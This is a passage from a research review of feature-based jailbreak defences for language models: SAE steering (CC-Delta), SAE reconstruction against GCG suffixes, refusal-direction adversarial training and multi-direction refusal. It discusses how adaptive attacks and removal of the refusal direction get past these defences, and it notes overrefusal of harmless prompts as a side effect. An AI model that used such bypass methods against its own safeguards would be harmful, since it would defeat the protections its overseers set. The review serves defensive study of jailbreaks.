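A single margin also describes only one choice between refusing and complying, so it can't represent the jailbreaks in which He and colleagues' model began with a refusal and then complied. It doesn't describe what an answer contains either, so it explains little about Das and colleagues' benign-prompt control, where there was probably no refusal to overcome.

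One could test the model on harmful requests by measuring each prompt's margin without steering, estimating the push from a weak edit at several layers, and predicting which prompts will flip at a higher strength. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues similarly try to predict whether steering will succeed, using the LLM's internal states after the first few tokens of a reply. If margins and pushes measured on one wording failed to predict results on a paraphrase, each wording would need its own prediction.

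## What defences built on features show about layers and prompts

If a jailbreak works by changing certain features, changing them back should make the model refuse again. Several defences use this idea, so their results are a separate test of the findings about attacks. But a defence can also stop an attack by garbling the model's replies, by making it refuse more requests of all kinds, or by disrupting an adversarial suffix that works only in its exact form.

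### Correcting the features that a jailbreak changes

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, a paper from a workshop at the 2026 ICML conference, describes a defence called CC-Delta. The researchers placed harmful requests inside jailbreak wrappers, which leave the wording of the request intact. For each SAE feature, they then compared the same words with and without the wrapper:

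d = (average on the plain request) − (average on the same words inside the wrapper)

A feature that averages 6 on the plain request and 2 inside the wrapper has a difference of 4.

They did this for 2,020 pairs, made from 404 requests and five wrappers. They discarded features that changed in more than 95% of the pairs, since those probably respond to formatting that the wrappers share. They then kept the features that passed a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired differences tend to fall on one side of zero, and ranked them by their median difference divided by its standard deviation.

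The ranking probably matters more than the test. With 2,020 pairs, even a tiny shift can pass the test, and pairs that share a request or a wrapper aren't independent. But a feature's median difference is zero unless the feature shifts in at least half of the pairs, and each wrapper accounts for only a fifth of them. The top-ranked features must therefore respond to at least three of the five wrappers, so the ranking favours features that many jailbreaks change.

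When the model runs, CC-Delta adds each selected feature's average difference, Δ, to its current value and decodes the result. It also adds back the SAE's reconstruction error. The whole procedure is equivalent to adding one fixed vector:

x′ = x + α Σ Δ_f w_f

where the sum covers the selected features and w_f is the direction of feature f. CC-Delta is therefore ordinary activation steering with a carefully built vector. Every prompt gets the same push, whether or not it contains a jailbreak, so the defence doesn't measure what a particular attack changed and reverse it.

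### Safety gains and their cost

The researchers tested four chat models against PAIR and 12 fixed-method attacks, six of them wrappers and six rewriters. Their safety score is 100 minus the average harmfulness of the replies. For comparison, they built a dense steering vector by contrastive activation addition from jailbreak prompts and plain harmful requests, without an SAE.

The table gives safety scores on the 12 attacks. For the two steering methods, the scores are for the best setting that did not lower MMLU, fluency or IFEval (a test of instruction following) by more than 10 points.

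| Model | Layer | No defence | Written reminder | Dense steering | CC-Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 14 of 26 | 53.9 | 60.1 | 60.4 | 63.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 of 42 | 56.2 | 63.8 | 70.1 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17 of 32 | 67.5 | 77.3 | 67.4 | 74.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19 of 28 | 53.3 | 64.1 | 57.3 | 70.4 |

CC-Delta clearly beat dense steering on Llama and Qwen, but only barely on Gemma 2 9B. On Llama, a written reminder to behave responsibly did better than both, with almost no loss of usefulness. On Qwen, latent adversarial training (LAT), which trains a model to withstand harmful disturbances to its activations, scored 79.5 and reduced usefulness less than CC-Delta did.

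Part of CC-Delta's advantage may come from finer control. Dense steering can vary only its strength, while CC-Delta can also vary the number of features. The dense steering strength chosen for Llama had almost no effect on safety or usefulness, perhaps because the next strength up exceeded the 10-point limit. Testing more strengths might have narrowed the gap between the two methods.

With no limit on the damage, both methods reached safety scores of at least 97 on every model, but fluency fell to about 20 out of 100 or lower.

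Seven of the 12 attacks, including all the rewriters, were not used to choose the features. On these seven attacks, CC-Delta balanced safety and usefulness better than dense steering in all four models. Kirch and colleagues' probes, by contrast, did little better than guessing on unfamiliar attack formats. Applying a fixed shift is easier than probing because it doesn't require recognising the attack.

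PAIR was much harder to stop. Within the 10-point limit, CC-Delta raised safety scores from 17–22 to 25–36. Allowing a 25-point loss raised them to 34–68. PAIR can adapt to a defence because it revises its prompts in response to the target's replies, although it's unclear from the paper whether those replies came from the defended model. The researchers didn't test an attack that uses the steered model's gradients to search for a suffix.

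Under the 10-point limit, the defence reduced ordinary performance most on IFEval, where scores fell by 7 to 9 points, while MMLU scores fell by less than 3. Across settings, instruction following declined almost linearly as safety rose. This suggests the defence could work in another way, by making the model follow instructions less closely. Many wrappers are instructions, such as an order to adopt a persona, and such a model may ignore the wrapper and refuse the request inside it. If so, the corrected features would have more to do with following instructions than with recognising harm.

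### What the selected features and layers reveal

All of the top 25 features in Llama were less active inside the wrappers, and 19 were inactive. This resembles Yeo and colleagues' finding that successful disguises weaken refusal features. However, a wrapper also puts a long passage before the request, and some features may simply respond to words near the start of a prompt. Harmless wrappers of the same length would test this, but the researchers didn't include them or a comparison with randomly chosen features.

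The comparisons show that selection matters. On Llama, comparing whole prompts instead of matching words worsened the balance of safety and usefulness, as did dropping the statistical filter. Making both changes produced a safe but badly damaged model.

Dense steering stopped improving safety when the researchers applied word matching to it. A version of CC-Delta that used every feature would add nearly the same vector as this dense version. Most of the difference between plain and wrapped requests therefore seems not to help restore refusal, and the useful part lies in a subset of tens to hundreds of features.

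CC-Delta provides little evidence about layer choice. The researchers tried only the middle of the model and the layers on either side, because earlier steering studies had favoured the middle. For Qwen, they had an SAE at just one layer. If "middle" means half the number of layers, the best layer in each of the other three models was at the edge of the range they tried, so a wider search might have found a better one.

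### Passing activations through an SAE

A defence can also use an SAE without selecting any features. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced the residual stream at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction. Unlike CC-Delta, the method discards whatever the SAE does not capture. They report that it cut jailbreak success by up to a factor of five.

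They adapted their main attacks to the defence. They used GCG to create suffixes for each undefended model, then ran a new search on the defended model, through the SAE. The table shows the attack success rate on about 218 HarmBench requests per model.

| Model | Undefended, old suffix | Defended, no suffix | Defended, old suffix | Defended, new suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.2% | 8.3% | 7.1% | 23.9% |
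| Gemma 2 9B | 77.3% | 1.8% | 9.2% | 38.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 74.8% | 33.5% | 38.5% | 41.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5% | 26.1% | 22.5% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.1% | 10.1% | 18.1% | 5.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 53.2% | 16.1% | 9.6% | 16.1% |

On the two smaller Gemma models, the new suffixes worked several times as often as the old ones, so testing only the old suffixes would have greatly overstated the protection. On both Llama models, the new suffixes did worse than no suffix, so a sensible attacker would leave them out. If the attacker uses whichever option works best on each model, the defence reduces the ASR by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3.

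That reduction is still useful, but the Llama results suggest that the search failed, and an effective suffix may still exist. Saiyed and colleagues argue that the defence doesn't hide information from the attacker, since gradients can flow through the SAE. However, gradients flow only through active features. With 64 active features, the gradient for a token is confined to at most 64 of Llama 3.1 8B's 4,096 dimensions, and it doesn't show that a different token might switch on an inactive feature. Searches through the SAE also ended further from their target, as one would expect if the SAE obstructed them.

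A longer search might overcome this. When Saiyed and colleagues tripled the number of search steps, suffixes made for the defended Llama 8B became more effective on the undefended one, rising from 24% to 64%. Old suffixes did no better against the defended model than before. Saiyed and colleagues conclude that longer searches don't easily bypass the defence, but the old suffixes weren't designed to get past an SAE. The paper doesn't report how well the longer search's new suffixes work on the defended model, which would be a better test of that conclusion.

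The other attack, BEAST, doesn't use gradients, but it was too weak to settle the question. On four of the six undefended models, its suffixes did worse than no suffix. The defence had less effect on 1,500 existing jailbreak prompts. Average ASR fell from 23% to 16% as scored by one judge and from 45% to 41% as scored by another, and both differences were within the margin of error. The SAE may therefore mainly disrupt finely tuned strings of tokens.

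### Robustness and usefulness by layer

Saiyed and colleagues compared layers by placing SAEs at different depths and testing the old suffixes. The table shows how often the suffixes still worked.

| Layer | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Qwen2.5 7B (28 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5% | 31.6% |
| 7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 11 | 0.9% | 11.0% |
| 15 | 0.5% | 16.2% |
| 19 | 0.5% | 32.4% |
| 23 | 7.3% | 59.6% |
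| 27 | 6.0% | 53.7% |

The suffixes worked 58.8% of the time on the undefended Qwen model, and an SAE at a late layer gave it almost no protection. In Gemma 2 9B, the success rate was 0.9% with an SAE at layer 5 and 51.4% with one at layer 35.

This pattern shows at which layers a disturbance breaks a suffix that was designed without it. As with Lin and colleagues' attack images, early layers may look fragile only because more layers follow them, and neither result shows which layers are responsible for refusal.

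The choice of SAE can matter more than the layer. In the main experiment, an SAE with about 65,000 features at layer 19 of Llama 8B let 22.5% of the old suffixes succeed. In the layer comparison, a different SAE at the same layer let 0.5% succeed.

Sparser SAEs gave more protection. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the ASR for old suffixes was 0.9% with about 11 active features per token and 21.2% with about 310. The same trend in Llama is a difference between roughly one successful reply and five. An SAE with fewer active features usually reconstructs activations less accurately, so the reconstruction error may be what stops the suffix. Adding random noise of the same size would test that, but Saiyed and colleagues don't report such a control. CC-Delta adds the error back, and its performance had no consistent link to sparsity across 13 SAEs, which fits this explanation.

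Saiyed and colleagues conclude that early layers give the most robustness, while intermediate layers best balance robustness with usefulness. Their evidence for the second claim is weak because they didn't test ordinary tasks at each layer, so the effect on a normal user is unknown. They instead judged side effects by how often the model answered harmful requests that had no suffix, which was 12.2% with an SAE at layer 5 of Gemma and 23.9% with one at layer 27 of Llama. Even by this measure, the early SAE doesn't look harmful, since the undefended Gemma model answered 29.6% of such requests in the main experiment.

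### Training a model to refuse without its refusal direction

Yu and colleagues change the model's weights instead. Their earlier reset of the refusal component stopped most attacks but barely changed scores on two general benchmarks, so it didn't work by damaging the model. The steady scores are a little odd, because adding the refusal direction can make models refuse harmless requests. Perhaps the reset was strong enough to restore refusals that an attack had suppressed, but too weak to make the model refuse harmless requests.

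Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) teaches a model to refuse harmful requests even when its refusal direction is removed. It removes the direction in a random half of the training passes for harmful requests, and also trains the model to answer harmless requests normally. Since training changes the model's activations, ReFAT recalculates the direction every four steps. It removes nothing when the finished model runs.

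The table gives the ASR for Llama 3 8B under different kinds of training. The last column shows results for an attack that removes the refusal direction while the model runs.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% |
| LAT | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% |

GCG and PAIR searched for prompts that worked on the trained models, so these attacks could adapt to the defence. ReFAT also greatly reduced attack success on Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. MMLU scores changed by less than a point in all three models, but the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that Mistral answered fell from 92.4% to 88.4%.

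Ordinary refusal training on the same data barely helped Llama, so the improvement came from removing the direction during training. But LAT also made Llama resist GCG, and left it almost as vulnerable as before to removal of the direction. A model can therefore resist a suffix attack while still depending on that direction. LAT may have made the direction harder for a prompt to suppress.

In ReFAT, Yu and colleagues removed the direction from all layers or from only the last 75%, 50% or 25%, and training was usually most stable with the last 75% or 50%. A follow-up, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), found that using one direction for the whole of Llama 3 8B balanced robustness and ability better than using a separate direction for each layer. Removing the direction too often during training made the model refuse too much.

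Prompt wording still mattered after ReFAT. Some successful GCG prompts made the model respond in Italian or slang, and Yu and colleagues suggest that the instructions they used to compute the refusal direction weren't varied enough to cover such language.

### Beyond one direction

Removing one direction is also an incomplete test for some newer models. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), Qwen3 8B needed at least three directions removed before the ASR passed 50%. The number may depend partly on how developers train refusals. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) linked the concentrated refusal directions in a small OLMo 2 model to repetitive openings in its training refusals. More varied openings could make refusal harder to remove.

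In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) deliberately try to create backup refusal directions. They find a direction whose removal ends refusal, train the model to refuse without it, then find another and train with both removed, and so on. At each stage they remove the directions from every layer. Across five models and six prompt attacks, the average attack success rate was 1.6%, and the models still answered 88.5% of benign prompts on average.

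The formal test of whether the directions are independent is very weak, since a new direction passes if just 0.001% of its length lies outside the earlier ones. The training is better evidence of independence, because it makes the model refuse with all the earlier directions removed. Benign prompts are also an important check. On Llama 2 7B, ordinary refusal training cut the average ASR from 14.2% to 2.2%, but it also cut the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the model answered from 72% to 30%.

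An attacker with the weights can also calculate a new refusal direction after the defence is in place, using different prompts or another layer. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, argue that training against one estimated direction, as ReFAT does, leaves this option open. Their defence tries to make harmful and harmless requests overlap along whatever direction the attacker would find. It reduces

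d = (difference between the class averages)² / (sum of the class variances)

measured along the refusal direction. If the averages are 4 apart and each class has a variance of 1, d is 16/2 = 8. If the averages move to within 1 of each other, d falls to 0.5. The training can concentrate on the layers where d is largest, since an attacker could choose any of them.

Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defences, including ReFAT, on eight models with up to 14 billion parameters. They let the attacker choose the layer and scored coherence and false refusals as well as harm. INSEP had the best average score. A model that still refuses after this training must distinguish harmful requests in some other way, but the training objective doesn't specify which directions or layers it will use.
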